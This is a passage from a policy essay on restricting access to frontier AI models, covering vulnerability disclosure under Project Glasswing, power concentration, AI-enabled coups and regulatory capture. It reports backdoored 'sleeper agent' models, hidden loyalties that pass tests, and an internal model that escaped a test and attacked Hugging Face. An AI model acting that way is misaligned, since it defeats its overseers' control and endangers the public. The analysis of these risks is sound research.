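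They thought licensing would probably be excessive for the models of 2023, and warned that regulation can strengthen established companies. Anthropic at first favoured disclosure laws, partly because nobody knew what form the risks would take. In June 2026, after Mythos Preview, its chief executive, Amodei, argued in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that the time for binding rules had come. He proposed mandatory outside testing of large models for four risks: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that failed, but only because of those risks and with protections against political favouritism.

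Opponents of restrictions want stronger evidence before any are imposed. *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, argues that capable open models should be legal by default unless they pose an unacceptable risk that cheaper measures cannot reduce. For instance, banks can block suspicious payments, and suppliers can control the ingredients of weapons. The commentary also called the advantage that the best models gave bad actors "negligible", but that judgement soon looked wrong for hacking. Within a year, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos Preview had completed a 32-step simulated attack on a company network (recounted in Happe, Cito and Wachter, *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security*, 2026). The demand for evidence is more convincing in biology, where a high score on a virology test does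 not show that a novice could carry out the laboratory work.

### Giving defenders a head start

Access restrictions can also change who gets a capability first. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025), from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, develops this idea as "differential access". It describes three approaches for increasingly risky cyber capabilities: promote access, manage access, or deny it by default. Even under the strictest approach, defenders get priority so that they can prepare before attackers obtain similar tools.

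Giving defenders access first can help because they and attackers often look for the same software flaws. A defender who finds a flaw first can deny it to every attacker, but only if the people who maintain the software write a repair and users install it. Attackers can also study the repair to work out the original flaw. Jim Reavis of the Cloud Security Alliance, quoted in TechTarget's *First month of Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*, calls such a repair a "complete blueprint" for an attack.

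The industry's disclosure rules allow for this delay. Anthropic explains that researchers conventionally publish a flaw 90 days after discovering it or about 45 days after a patch is available, whichever comes first. A model that finds thousands of flaws at once makes that schedule much harder to keep.

### What early access to Mythos achieved

Project Glasswing quickly produced results for organisations that could repair their own code. By late May, Anthropic and its partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Cloudflare, which provides internet infrastructure, found about 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic says Claude Mythos found over 10,000 major software vulnerabilities*.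 Everyone who installs the updated browser benefits from these fixes, even without access to Mythos.

Open-source software, which often depends on a few volunteers, was harder to fix. By May, Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Mythos rated 6,202 of them high or critical in severity. Help Net Security's *Anthropic* (2026) reports that Anthropic and six outside security firms checked 1,752 of those. About 91% were real flaws, but only 62% were as serious as the model had rated them.

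Anthropic (2026) keeps a public count of the flaws it has reported to open-source maintainers. The May figures below come from Coopersmith's (2026) mailing-list post, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard*.

| | May 22 | November 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects affected | 281 | 680 |
| Flaws Anthropic knows to be patched | 97 | 629 |
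| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported flaws with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share patched doubled, but the backlog tripled.

A much lower figure for fixes also circulated in November. *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 217 fixes among 37,966 findings, or 0.6%. Its publisher, VulnCheck, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data on software flaws. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared the two counts and found that Anthropic's 629 includes every flaw for which maintainers have published a fix, whether or not they replied to the report. Anthropic's ledger marks only 217 of those as "fixed". The total of 37,966 also includes many findings that Anthropic has not yet reported, which maintainers could hardly have fixed. The 12% figure is therefore better for judging how maintainers respond. The larger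 total still matters for judging how many possible weaknesses remain, although many may turn out to be duplicates or false alarms.

Several bottlenecks slowed the work. Anthropic says human review limits how fast it can report flaws, and that it holds confirmed findings it has not had the capacity to send. Some maintainers asked it to slow down. Since October it has offered projects an optional scanning service, and at their request has sent nearly 5,000 reports without checking them first. In May, Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer tool curl, spent hours on five supposedly confirmed findings and ended up with one minor flaw. By VulnCheck's count, curl rejected 19 of 34 later reports, confirmed six as low severity and had yet to assess nine.

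VulnCheck has linked 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, and knows of attackers exploiting only two of them. It takes this as a sign that Anthropic exaggerated the danger, but the number exploited would also be low if defenders had fixed the flaws in time.

It is also hard to say how much the exclusivity helped. Business customers using Claude Security, a separate product built on the weaker Opus 4.7 model, patched 2,100 flaws in three weeks, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Project Glasswing Targets Safer AI Agents Before They Go Rogue*. A company scanning its own code does not have to persuade an overworked volunteer to fix it. Glasswing's partners had the same advantage, but outsiders cannot see most of their repairs, so the public figures probably understate what the programme achieved. Those partners and the people who use their software benefited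 most clearly. An organisation outside the programme that wrote its own code got little direct help.

### How long does the head start last?

Defenders' head start ends when attackers can do the same work with a model that nobody can monitor or switch off. In 2023 Anderljung and colleagues found that other developers commonly matched or improved on new results within one to two years. Some were faster. DeepMind, for example, had a model that outperformed GPT-3 about seven months after OpenAI announced it.

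A rival to Mythos Preview appeared much sooner. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in the same month, April 2026, and Happe and colleagues describe the two models' abilities as comparable. OpenAI kept safeguards on the public version, so its release did not by itself give attackers free use of the capability. Anthropic's June forecast implies that many other companies will have models of this class between December 2026 and June 2027. If the forecast is right, and some of those companies publish their models' weights or have weak safeguards, thousands of the reported open-source flaws may still be unpatched when attackers gain the capability.

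The gap can close earlier for particular tasks, since an open-weight model that trails the frontier on general tests may still be good enough for a given attack. Until recently, automated hacking required frontier models that people could reach only through their developers. Happe and colleagues cite newer research in which small models that people can run on their own hardware achieved competitive results. Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 also succeeded at the exploit task from the June jailbreak.

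Attackers already use AI, even though the strongest models are not freely available. Reports from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google show criminals and state-linked groups using it mostly to speed up familiar work, such as writing malicious software and phishing messages, and rarely for new kinds of attack. Attacks have since become more automated. In July 2026, researchers documented JadePuffer, the first known ransomware operation run entirely by an AI model. Another attacker used autonomous open-source software built around a model to break into Thailand's Ministry of Finance. Google has also confirmed that attackers used an AI-developed exploit for a previously unknown flaw.

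Happe and colleagues conclude that AI favours attackers in the short term, though it may eventually make good defence more widely available. These incidents make it more urgent to give defenders good tools, but they also show that attackers can do a great deal with the models they already have. Withholding the best model may prevent the most sophisticated attacks while doing little about the rest.

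### Hacking and biology compared

Defenders have a reasonable chance of catching up in software because they can test their own systems repeatedly and one patch can protect millions of users. Restricted access makes most sense here as a temporary measure, with the time used to repair important code and help its maintainers. It does less for old industrial equipment that nobody can update. Its operators may need to isolate it from the internet, and restricting the model for longer would not remove that need.

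Biological attacks are harder to start than cyberattacks. Happe and colleagues contrast the high cost of setting up a laboratory with the minimal cost of using an ordinary AI model for hacking. Fewer people can therefore attempt a biological attack, but the worst one would do far more harm, because a pathogen copies itself and spreads. Hendrycks and colleagues expect new threats to outpace cures, and many viruses still have no cure. Early access could help vaccine researchers, but they still could not protect a population as quickly as Mozilla can update a browser.

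The physical steps also offer places to intervene without controlling the AI model. Anderljung and colleagues want companies that make DNA to screen orders for dangerous sequences. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored providers should make DNA for customers, so that individuals do not own the machines. These checks apply whichever model a customer used, and they keep working after open-weight models catch up. They are one form of resilience, which means preparing for a world where the capability has already spread.

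If those checks are weak, the model's developer has to do more to prevent misuse. It can block the most dangerous requests and still offer the model to the public, as Anthropic does with Fable, though legitimate biologists lose some help. A government or company that restricts hacking capabilities can set a date to reconsider the restriction, based on how many important systems have been repaired and what rival models can do. For an engineered pathogen with no available defence, there may be no such date, and the few people with access to the capability could keep that access indefinitely.

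## How could restricted access help a few people take or keep power?

Critics of restricted access fear that a small group could turn a temporary advantage into lasting power. The group would first have to gain money, political influence or military force by using a capability that others lack, and then use those gains to stay ahead or to weaken whoever might stop it. If rivals get the same capability before the second step, the group has benefited from a head start but has not secured lasting power.

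Developers already take the early steps when they use unreleased models to speed up their own research. The last step is still a forecast, since nobody is known to have used exclusive access to a frontier model to take over a government or shut out all competitors.

### Howard's warning in 2023

Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, made an early version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), a reply to the licensing proposal by Anderljung and colleagues. He claims that nobody can make a general-purpose tool, such as a pen, a computer or an AI model, impossible to misuse. He concludes that a regulator that insists on safe models will end up confining the public to a narrow service such as ChatGPT, while people inside the company keep the full model, which they can retrain, study from the inside and use without restrictions.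 In his view, they can then build the next model faster than anyone outside.

Howard expected restricted access to lead some ambitious people to steal the model weights, or get them through bribery or blackmail. Others would seek senior posts at the developers, or at the agencies that decide who may build models. The most powerful technology would then belong to very rich or unscrupulous groups, which could become stronger than any state.

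Howard also argues that restrictions cannot work because weights are easy to copy. This is in tension with his claim that restricted access gives a few people an advantage, since an advantage that anyone can copy does not last. He answers that thieves and rich organisations would get the copies while the public still had no access. That could be true for a time, but the public would gain access once one thief published the weights, as happened with Meta's LLaMA.

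He put the cost of training a leading model at about $100 million, which many companies and most governments could afford. That estimate is now out of date, and the higher cost strengthens his argument. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, puts the full cost in the billions. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, he warns of a "permissioned frontier", where scientists can do the most advanced work only by joining one of a few secretive companies. He accepts that AI could help people make biological weapons, but objects that few people examine the assumption that access should be centralised.

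### The economic route

A developer with a better model can use it to improve its products, cut its costs or trade on financial markets. It can spend the profits on more computing power and staff to train an even better model. Howard thought companies such as Google had further advantages, because Google makes its own chips, runs its own data centres and collects data from its users.

People can make money from knowing early what AI can do. In February 2026, Anthropic released Claude Cowork, a product with plug-ins for work such as sales and finance, and investors responded with a trillion-dollar sell-off of software shares (Angelo, 2026, *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort*). Insider-trading law limits how employees can use advance news of such a release. It would do less to stop a developer from trading on more accurate market forecasts that its unreleased model made from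 public information. This use is hypothetical, and it would become less profitable as other traders acquired similar models.

Developers can also limit what their customers build. Asawa and Gonzalez warn in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power* that a few companies could become single points of failure for all the products that depend on their models. The clearest example so far is Anthropic's hidden downgrade of Fable 5 for users who seemed to be training competing models. Anthropic made the downgrade visible after researchers protested. Konwinski objects that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make.

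### The political route

A government could use advanced AI to watch its citizens. US agencies can already buy personal data that Americans have shared with private companies, but analysing all of it takes a lot of work. Amodei argued in June that AI could analyse this data at enormous scale and infer the most intimate details of every citizen's life, which current civil liberties law was not written to address.

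Better advice is a less dramatic source of power. An agency with a much stronger legal model than its opponents have could find more weaknesses in their cases and write rules that are harder to challenge. Amodei proposes that anyone facing adverse government action should have access to AI at least as capable as the AI the government is using against them. A company could gain a similar advantage in lobbying or litigation. Officials also depend on developers for technical knowledge, because few people outside the companies understand how the most capable models work. Asawa and Gonzalez think regulation will fail if officials remain this dependent. The dependence also gives companies an opportunity to capture their regulators.

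Persuasion works differently, because it requires a large audience. Amodei warned in a January 2026 essay, quoted in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), that AI companies could use their products to "brainwash their massive consumer user base". This danger arises when many people use a model that one company controls. Admitting more users to a hosted model would increase the company's reach, so the danger is an argument for outside checks on the model's behaviour or for competing models, not simply for more access.

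The political route leads to lasting power only if the holder can stop others from catching up. In *Locked Down*, Leicht explains how AI might make this possible. A government with the most advanced AI could use it to watch developers who are close behind, track the production and use of advanced chips, and speed up its own research to widen the gap. The owner of a printing press, by contrast, could not use it to stop others from printing. A company could do some of this alone, but it has no authority to inspect a rival's data centre, so Leicht's scenario needs a state or a company working closely with one.

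### The coercive route

Rulers who use force have always depended on other people. Soldiers can refuse to fire, and officials can delay or leak orders. Amodei argues that a fully automated drone army could carry out unlawful orders that trained humans would be more likely to refuse. Such an army is still in the future, but software can already attack computers without a team of hackers. Leicht recounts that OpenAI's leading internal model broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, without being told to.

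That incident shows that a developer may have a serious offensive capability before it releases anything, but not that the developer could take over a country. A cyberattack can steal secrets or disrupt a power grid, but occupying a capital still requires people or machines on the ground. Factories would have to build any weapons an AI model designs, and many people would notice.

Amodei compares a country with powerful AI facing one three years behind to Second World War Marines facing medieval swordsmen. His forecast is about countries separated by years, but the gaps between leading American developers have been much shorter.

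### *AI-Enabled Coups*

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from the research organisation Forethought, gives the most detailed account of how these capabilities could lead to a seizure of power. It considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategic planning, persuasion and cyberattack. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many people, any of whom might refuse or warn others. If AI could do their work, a very small group, or even one person, might be able to seize power without them. The report argues that this could happen even in an established democracy.

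One way is to build AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president or general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that put his orders above the law. He could defend the change publicly as cheaper or as necessary in an emergency. The danger is that he could later give an illegal order without needing any human to carry it out.

Someone who controls a model's training, such as the head of an AI company, could give the model a hidden loyalty. It would behave normally in tests but serve that person when it mattered. If it also helped to train its successors, it could pass the loyalty on, perhaps eventually to a model that an army deploys. In *Sleeper Agents*, Hubinger and colleagues (2024) demonstrated part of this by training models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety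 training, which shows that such training may not remove a hidden behaviour, although a trigger for bad code is much simpler than lasting loyalty to a person.

The third danger is exclusive access to capabilities that would help with a coup. A few executives or officials could set many copies of an AI to work on strategy, hacking or weapons while nobody else had anything comparable. They might gain influence gradually and legally before doing anything that looked like a coup.

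| Danger | What it requires | Where others could stop it |
|---|---|---|
| AI loyal to one leader | AI that can replace soldiers and officials; wide deployment; a leader who can set its instructions | Rules that make AI refuse unlawful orders; a ban on one person changing its instructions; legislatures and courts that act before deployment |
| Hidden loyalties | Control over training; colleagues who do not notice; a model that passes every test; deployment somewhere powerful | Audits of training data and weights; records of who changed what; military systems from several independent developers |
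| Exclusive access | A large enough lead; computing power to run many copies; use without safeguards or witnesses | Monitoring of in-house use; limits on versions that obey any request; sharing the capability with other institutions |

Of the three dangers, only exclusive access is directly about who may use a model. Opening a model to the public would not stop a president from giving orders to a robot army. It would not by itself reveal a hidden loyalty either, though outside experts with equally good tools would have a better chance of finding one. The dangers can also combine. For example, an executive with exclusive access could ask the model how to hide a loyalty from the company's own auditors.

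A leader who tries to seize power by replacing human subordinates with AI also takes a risk, because he loses the people who could check whether the AI is still obeying him. If the AI's real aims differed from his, he might hand power to it instead of taking it himself.

### How a pause on release can widen the gap

A company that stops releasing new models can still use them itself. The public then has only the company's older models while the company uses newer ones, so a measure meant to improve safety may increase the company's advantage.

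Suppose two developers are equally advanced, and one builds a model that makes its research 50% faster. If it keeps the model in-house for six months, it does nine months' worth of work at the original pace while its rival does six, and so gains a three-month lead. If it had released the model immediately, both would have sped up equally and neither would have gained a lead. Now suppose the developer releases that model after the six months but keeps a newer one that doubles the original pace. Over the next six months, it does 12 months' worth of work while its rival does nine, so its lead grows to six months.

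Withholding one model gives its developer a one-time advantage. The lead keeps growing only if the developer keeps withholding new models and its rivals fail to build or copy equally good ones. But rivals also have in-house models, so the gap between leading developers may stay small while the gap between them and everyone else grows.

The pause on general release that Anthropic announced on November 30 could widen the gap. Two other measures it announced that day could narrow it: a delay in training its next model, and a 14-day wait before using a new model in research on more capable AI. In the example above, a 14-day wait would take about a week's worth of work off the developer's three-month lead. Amodei wants Congress to require a wait of 60 to 90 days, which would take off 30 to 45 days' worth.

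Outsiders cannot easily tell whether Anthropic keeps to these limits. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. The 14-day wait also exempts safety and security research, and Anthropic decides which projects count. But Anthropic had already disclosed the training delay in its October filing for a stock market listing. A false statement there could bring legal penalties, so Tech Trenches believes some delay took place.

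The gap could soon become much larger. People at Anthropic and OpenAI are debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. That article summarises Mills (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, which drew on more than two dozen sources. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. The employees mainly fear that humans will lose control of the models. If the companies kept them in-house for that reason, they would also create the conditions Davidson and colleagues warn about.

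### What developers gain from unreleased models

Both companies' unreleased models are significantly more capable than their public ones, according to NDTV Profit's *'Will Be Able To Trick Us'*, another summary of the Axios report. The most visible evidence is in mathematics. In November an Anthropic mathematician presented a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, that was found with an unreleased version of Claude. An unreleased OpenAI model helped produce proofs for hundreds of other problems. Most mathematicians cannot use these models, although anyone can read the proofs.

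The gains in AI research itself matter more for lasting power. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, reports that by May Claude was writing more than 80% of the code the company added to its own systems, and that engineers were producing eight times as much code per day as in 2024. These figures overstate the gain in research if much of the extra code is routine, and they include work by models the public could also use.

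In one of the company's tests, Mythos Preview, a model that the public could not use, achieved a 52-fold speedup on a research optimisation task. A skilled human reaches about fourfold in four to eight hours. A developer can't expect its whole research programme to speed up that much, because research also involves choosing what to study and waiting for large experiments to finish. The company also reported that in April Claude completed an open-ended safety research project, proposing hypotheses and running experiments without human instruction at each step.

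Anthropic expects such gains to build on each other. In a statement that Willison quoted in November, the company describes "compute multipliers", discoveries that let it get more from the same computing power. It says competitors would find this advantage hard to replicate, because each new multiplier increases the effect of the earlier ones. It also predicts that Claude will eventually find them by itself. Howard described a similar feedback loop, but this prediction comes from a company that expects to benefit from it.

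Withholding a model can also set its developer back. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". A company also earns little from a model it does not sell, and it needs revenue to pay for the next one. Early versions of the critique tend to leave out these losses. Restriction strengthens a developer only if using the model in its own research is worth more than the lost sales, and there is not enough public data to compare the two. As AI does more of the research, keeping the best models in-house will probably become more worthwhile.

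### What limits the holder of a head start

Rival developers are the strongest limit so far on the power a company can gain by restricting access. Amodei wrote in November that the leading American companies are usually only a few months apart, and that they are rarely more than six to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. OpenAI had a comparable model in the same month that Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Rivals protect the public less if they all withhold their best models, because they can then keep up with one another while outsiders fall further behind.

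A lead of a few months may not be enough to take power, because armies, courts and factories change slowly and it takes time to turn a better model into money or weapons. But a short lead could be decisive in a cyberattack or in a coup that succeeds within days. If AI research accelerates, developers will make more progress each month, so a six-month lead in 2028 could matter far more than one in 2026.

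Employees can check a developer's executives by objecting, resigning or talking to reporters. Those who spoke to Axios revealed a debate that the companies had not announced. This check depends on developers needing a large staff. If AI takes over most of the research, fewer people will know what the best models are doing, and an executive will lose less when an employee quits. Anthropic and OpenAI have also promised outside evaluators access similar to an employee's. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, finds that the evaluators have not received all of it, partly because the companies have trade secrets to protect.

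Courts and customers can act only on what they know about. An Anthropic customer could challenge the government's order in June because it knew the order had cut off its access. Someone harmed by a company's secret use of an unreleased model might never learn of it. The June order also showed that a government can switch off a company's most advanced products within hours, so it is hard to picture a company ruling on its own against the state's wishes. But this government power offers less protection if the officials who hold it are the ones trying to take or keep power.

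Wide access can also threaten liberty. A dictator without a frontier developer could download an open-weight model, remove its refusals and use it to sort through intercepted messages or identify protesters. The developer of a hosted model could refuse to serve that government or close its account. Howard replies that most people are not malicious and would use powerful models to protect themselves and others. His argument is more convincing for finding software flaws than for surveillance, because citizens with the same model would still lack the police's cameras and authority, as in Shevlane's point about handcuffs. Wider access does most to check a ruler whose advantage comes from the model itself, and much less when the advantage comes from an office, an army or a data centre.

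### What Amodei says about his own industry's power

Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has given some of the plainest warnings about AI developers' power. In November 2025 he said he was "deeply uncomfortable" with a few companies and a few people making decisions about AI, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. Three months later, Angelo reports, he told an interviewer that power had become concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". In the January essay he ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, because the companies control large data centres, have the most expertise and can influence huge numbers of users.

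According to Quartz (2026), his colleague Jack Clark compared AI development to a car with a gas pedal and no brake, and said that people might one day want the option of slowing down.

In his fullest statement, in June, Amodei said that AI will soon be so capable that it "cannot safely be fully entrusted to either governments or companies". He cited the East India Company and the American Gilded Age as cases of businesses capturing a state or beginning to act like one. He therefore wants checks on both governments and companies, and more separation of power inside AI companies than private businesses usually have. His example of such separation is Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

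Critics can reasonably ask why someone with these worries keeps building the technology. Amodei answers that authoritarian states must not develop advanced AI first, and that a careful company in the lead can move others towards better practices. This gives Anthropic a reason to stay ahead, and the further ahead it is, the more the public has to rely on the checks on it.

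## Do licensing rules protect the companies that ask for them?

Several leading AI companies have asked governments to regulate them, and critics suspect that they want protection from competitors. This is usually called regulatory capture, which means shaping regulation to serve the regulated industry instead of the public. Requiring a licence to build or release frontier models would probably help today's leaders against some smaller rivals, because meeting the same requirements takes a much larger share of a small company's income. Showing that the leaders ask for licensing for this reason is harder. AI companies have also lobbied against regulation, and they can shut out some competitors without government help.

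### Stigler and the control of entry

In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), the economist George Stigler argued that industries as a rule acquire regulation and shape it mainly for their own benefit. A government can compel people to do things, which even the largest company cannot. An industry can use that power to get subsidies, keep out new firms, hold back substitute products or fix prices. Stigler thought established firms would usually rather keep out rivals than receive cash, because cash would attract new firms that would take a share of it. American oil import quotas, for example, cost consumers about $5 billion a year in higher prices. The industry would have gained as much from $2.5 billion in cash, but existing refiners would have had to share it with newcomers.

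Stigler's evidence came from industries that already had licences. The US Civil Aeronautics Board had allowed no new major airlines since its creation in 1938. The federal agency that insures bank deposits had used its powers to cut the rate of new bank openings by 60%.

Stigler also tested the theory on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s, when trucks were taking business from the railways. Texas and Louisiana allowed a truck that served only one railway station to carry 14,000 pounds, but a truck that served two or more, and so competed with the railway, only 7,000. Across the states, Stigler found looser limits where farmers owned many trucks, where railways mostly carried freight over distances then too long for trucks to compete, and where the roads were good. These three factors explained about half of the variation in limits for four-wheel trucks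 and a quarter for six-wheel trucks. Heavy trucks damage poor roads, so a legislature that cared only about the public would also have considered road quality. Both private interests and this public reason therefore seem to have shaped the limits.

Regulation gives an industry only some of what it wants. Small firms have political influence, so the smallest oil refiners got import quotas equal to 11.4% of their daily oil use, while the largest got only 3.8%. Official procedures are slow and costly. Regulation also gives powerful outsiders a say in the industry's affairs. In June 2026, for example, the Commerce Department used export controls against Anthropic's two best models.

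Critics think Stigler claimed too much. ProMarket picks out "as a rule" as his clearest overstatement. The economist Sam Peltzman defends a softer version, in which rules that improve health or safety can still reduce competition (summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation*, 2022). For example, large drug companies can more easily afford to prove that a new medicine is safe and effective, and many small American banks closed or merged after the financial reforms of 2010. Peltzman's version suits AI better than Stigler's because it allows that a safety rule can be useful and still favour large companies.

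### Bootleggers and Baptists

In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Bruce Yandle, then executive director of the US Federal Trade Commission, explained how such rules win support. When he reviewed proposed federal regulations in the 1970s, he expected companies to welcome his efforts to make the rules cheaper, but some feared he would get rid of them. He compared these companies to bootleggers, who sell alcohol illegally. Baptists support laws that close bars and liquor stores on Sundays because they object to drinking, while bootleggers support them because they get the Sunday trade. Regulators like these laws too because they are easy to administer.

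Yandle later called this a "crude theory" in *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect*, but it draws an important distinction between people's motives for supporting a law and the case for it. The Baptists may be right about alcohol even if bootleggers profit from the law, but their sincerity doesn't make the law a good one. In the AI debate, the Baptists are the researchers and campaigners who fear a catastrophe, and the bootleggers are the companies that would gain from the rules meant to prevent one. An executive who fears AI and owns shares in an AI company can be both.

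A licence for frontier models would be a control on entry in Stigler's sense. A ban on publishing model weights would restrict a substitute, because customers who can download a good model have less reason to pay for a hosted one. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) identifies three conditions that make regulatory capture more likely, and AI meets all of them: the technology changes fast, companies know more than their regulators, and a few companies hold most of the resources.

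### What a fixed cost does to a small company

Suppose every licensed developer must spend $20 million a year on testing, security and legal work. That is 0.2% of revenue for a company that takes in $10 billion a year, but 40% for one that takes in $50 million, and the smaller company may have to give up building models. Reason (2023) adds that large companies can also afford to negotiate with the licensing agency and influence what it requires, which may raise the cost for everyone else.

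This effect is weaker at the frontier than the percentages suggest. A company that wants to compete with Anthropic or OpenAI must first train a model, and Konwinski puts the full cost in the billions. If training costs $1 billion, the $20 million adds only 2%. If the rule covered small companies that adapt existing models, or open-source groups with almost no revenue, the $20 million would hurt them more.

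Delay could matter more than the fee. A large company can keep earning money from its older products while it waits six months for approval. A startup with one model may run out of money, or its model may be out of date by the time the licence arrives.

### The licensing debate of 2023

OpenAI's Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee in May 2023 that he would create an agency that "licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities" and could take the licence away, according to Fox News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman invites federal regulation on artificial intelligence*. He was slightly more cautious in his written *Testimony before the U.S. Senate* (Altman, 2023), which asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a crucial threshold of capabilities. Registration would let the government know who was building such models, and licensing would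 also let it stop them.

At the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 118-037*, Senator Dick Durbin remarked on how unusual it was for large companies to plead for regulation, and summed up their message as "stop me before I innovate again". But the companies wanted different rules. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, soon echoed Altman's proposal, according to Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer but it contains the answers*. IBM's witness wanted rules at "the point at which technology meets society", which would regulate particular uses of AI and leave companies free to build models.

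Opponents quickly accused the leading companies of seeking protection. The investor Marc Andreessen used Yandle's terms to cast the heads of AI companies as the bootleggers. Andrew Ng, who had led the Google Brain research team, said large companies were stirring up fear of AI because they would rather not compete with open-source models.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan made a more detailed argument in *Licensing is neither feasible nor effective for addressing AI risks*, published in AI as Normal Technology. They thought malicious developers would ignore a licensing law. The government could monitor data centres for large training runs, but as training became cheaper, it would have to monitor ever smaller data centres. They estimated that Falcon, then one of the best open-source language models, had cost less than $1 million to train. They therefore thought licensing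 would work for a few years at most. In the meantime, a handful of companies would dominate the market, a flaw in one model could affect thousands of products, and the licensed companies could dismiss their critics as uninformed outsiders.

Licensing could reduce competition without doing much for safety, because startups that obey the law would stay out of the market while criminals and some foreign developers ignored it. This is more likely when the dangerous capability costs less to develop. If developing it takes a billion-dollar training run, few people can break the law unnoticed, but more can as the cost falls.

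By May 2025 Altman had stopped campaigning for licensing and was telling senators that the United States should "keep doing the things that have worked for so long". Fortune (2025) described his testimony as "worlds away" from that of 2023. His change of position has more than one possible explanation. If OpenAI had wanted a licence mainly to keep out rivals, it had no less reason to want one in 2025, when it had more rivals. But the new administration was hostile to regulation, so a company might have judged that asking would gain it nothing, whether its motives were self-interested or sincere.

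### From "fear-mongering" to an "AI cartel"

In the autumn of 2025, David Sacks, a venture capitalist and President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also held the company mainly responsible for a "state regulatory frenzy" that he said was hurting startups (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Sacks was responding to a post by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. Clark called the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration in many areas (The Decoder, *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*). Amodei also rejected the charge, and the investor Reid Hoffman defended the company (Nolan, 2025, *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration*).

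In September 2026, Amodei proposed "pacing the frontier", in which leading developers and governments would slow AI development together. Altman and Elon Musk supported him. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that the plan would create a cartel, a group of companies that agree to limit competition among themselves. Amodei had asked for a narrow waiver from antitrust law so that companies could hold certain conversations about safety. The article compares this with a Depression-era plan by Gerard Swope, president of General Electric, for trade associations that would keep prices high. It also compares Amodei's plan to verify companies' safety practices with the publication of railway rates, which exposed any railway that secretly undercut the others.

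The article's economic argument is that AI companies lose money because each must spend heavily on training to keep up. If they all slowed down together, they could cut that spending without fearing that a rival would overtake them. New rules would burden smaller companies, and an agreement with China could restrain the cheap Chinese open-weight models that compete with American ones.

Companies could plausibly save money, but the historical comparisons are weaker. Swope's associations and the published railway rates were meant to keep prices up, whereas Amodei asked for permission to discuss safety. Companies could still misuse those conversations to learn when rivals plan to release a model, so the terms of a waiver would matter. The motive also fits some companies better than others. OpenAI's losses were growing, but Anthropic had just had two profitable quarters, according to *Who Should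 Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026).

Karpf believes Amodei is sincere but still objects to the plan. In his view, all of Amodei's proposals benefit Anthropic, partly because they would require other companies to adopt tests and audits that Anthropic already uses. He also doubts that outside evaluators with desks at Anthropic would stay independent, because if they earned a fifth of what the company's staff earn, they would eventually apply for jobs there. He compares them to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that failed to stop the fraud at its client Enron.

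People who agree that the industry should not write its own rules disagree about the alternative. The American Conservative fears that regulation will stifle new companies. Karpf wants the government to enforce rules more aggressively and make developers liable for the harm their products cause. In *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI*, Noah (2026) likewise calls Trump foolish for saying that AI needs no regulation, but does not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. In *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, Terry (2026) reports that when Amodei proposed further rules for Congress on November 30, they met a "chilly reception" outside his company.

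### How AI companies influence policy

Most of this debate concerns what companies ask for in public. In *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (2024), Wei, Ezell and colleagues tried to find out what companies do in private. In January and February 2024, they held 17 interviews with AI policy experts, asking what companies wanted from regulation and how companies tried to get it. The experts included a current and a former congressional staffer, academics, and people from think tanks and advocacy groups in the United States, the European Union and Britain. The researchers excluded anyone then affiliated with a company that develops general-purpose models.

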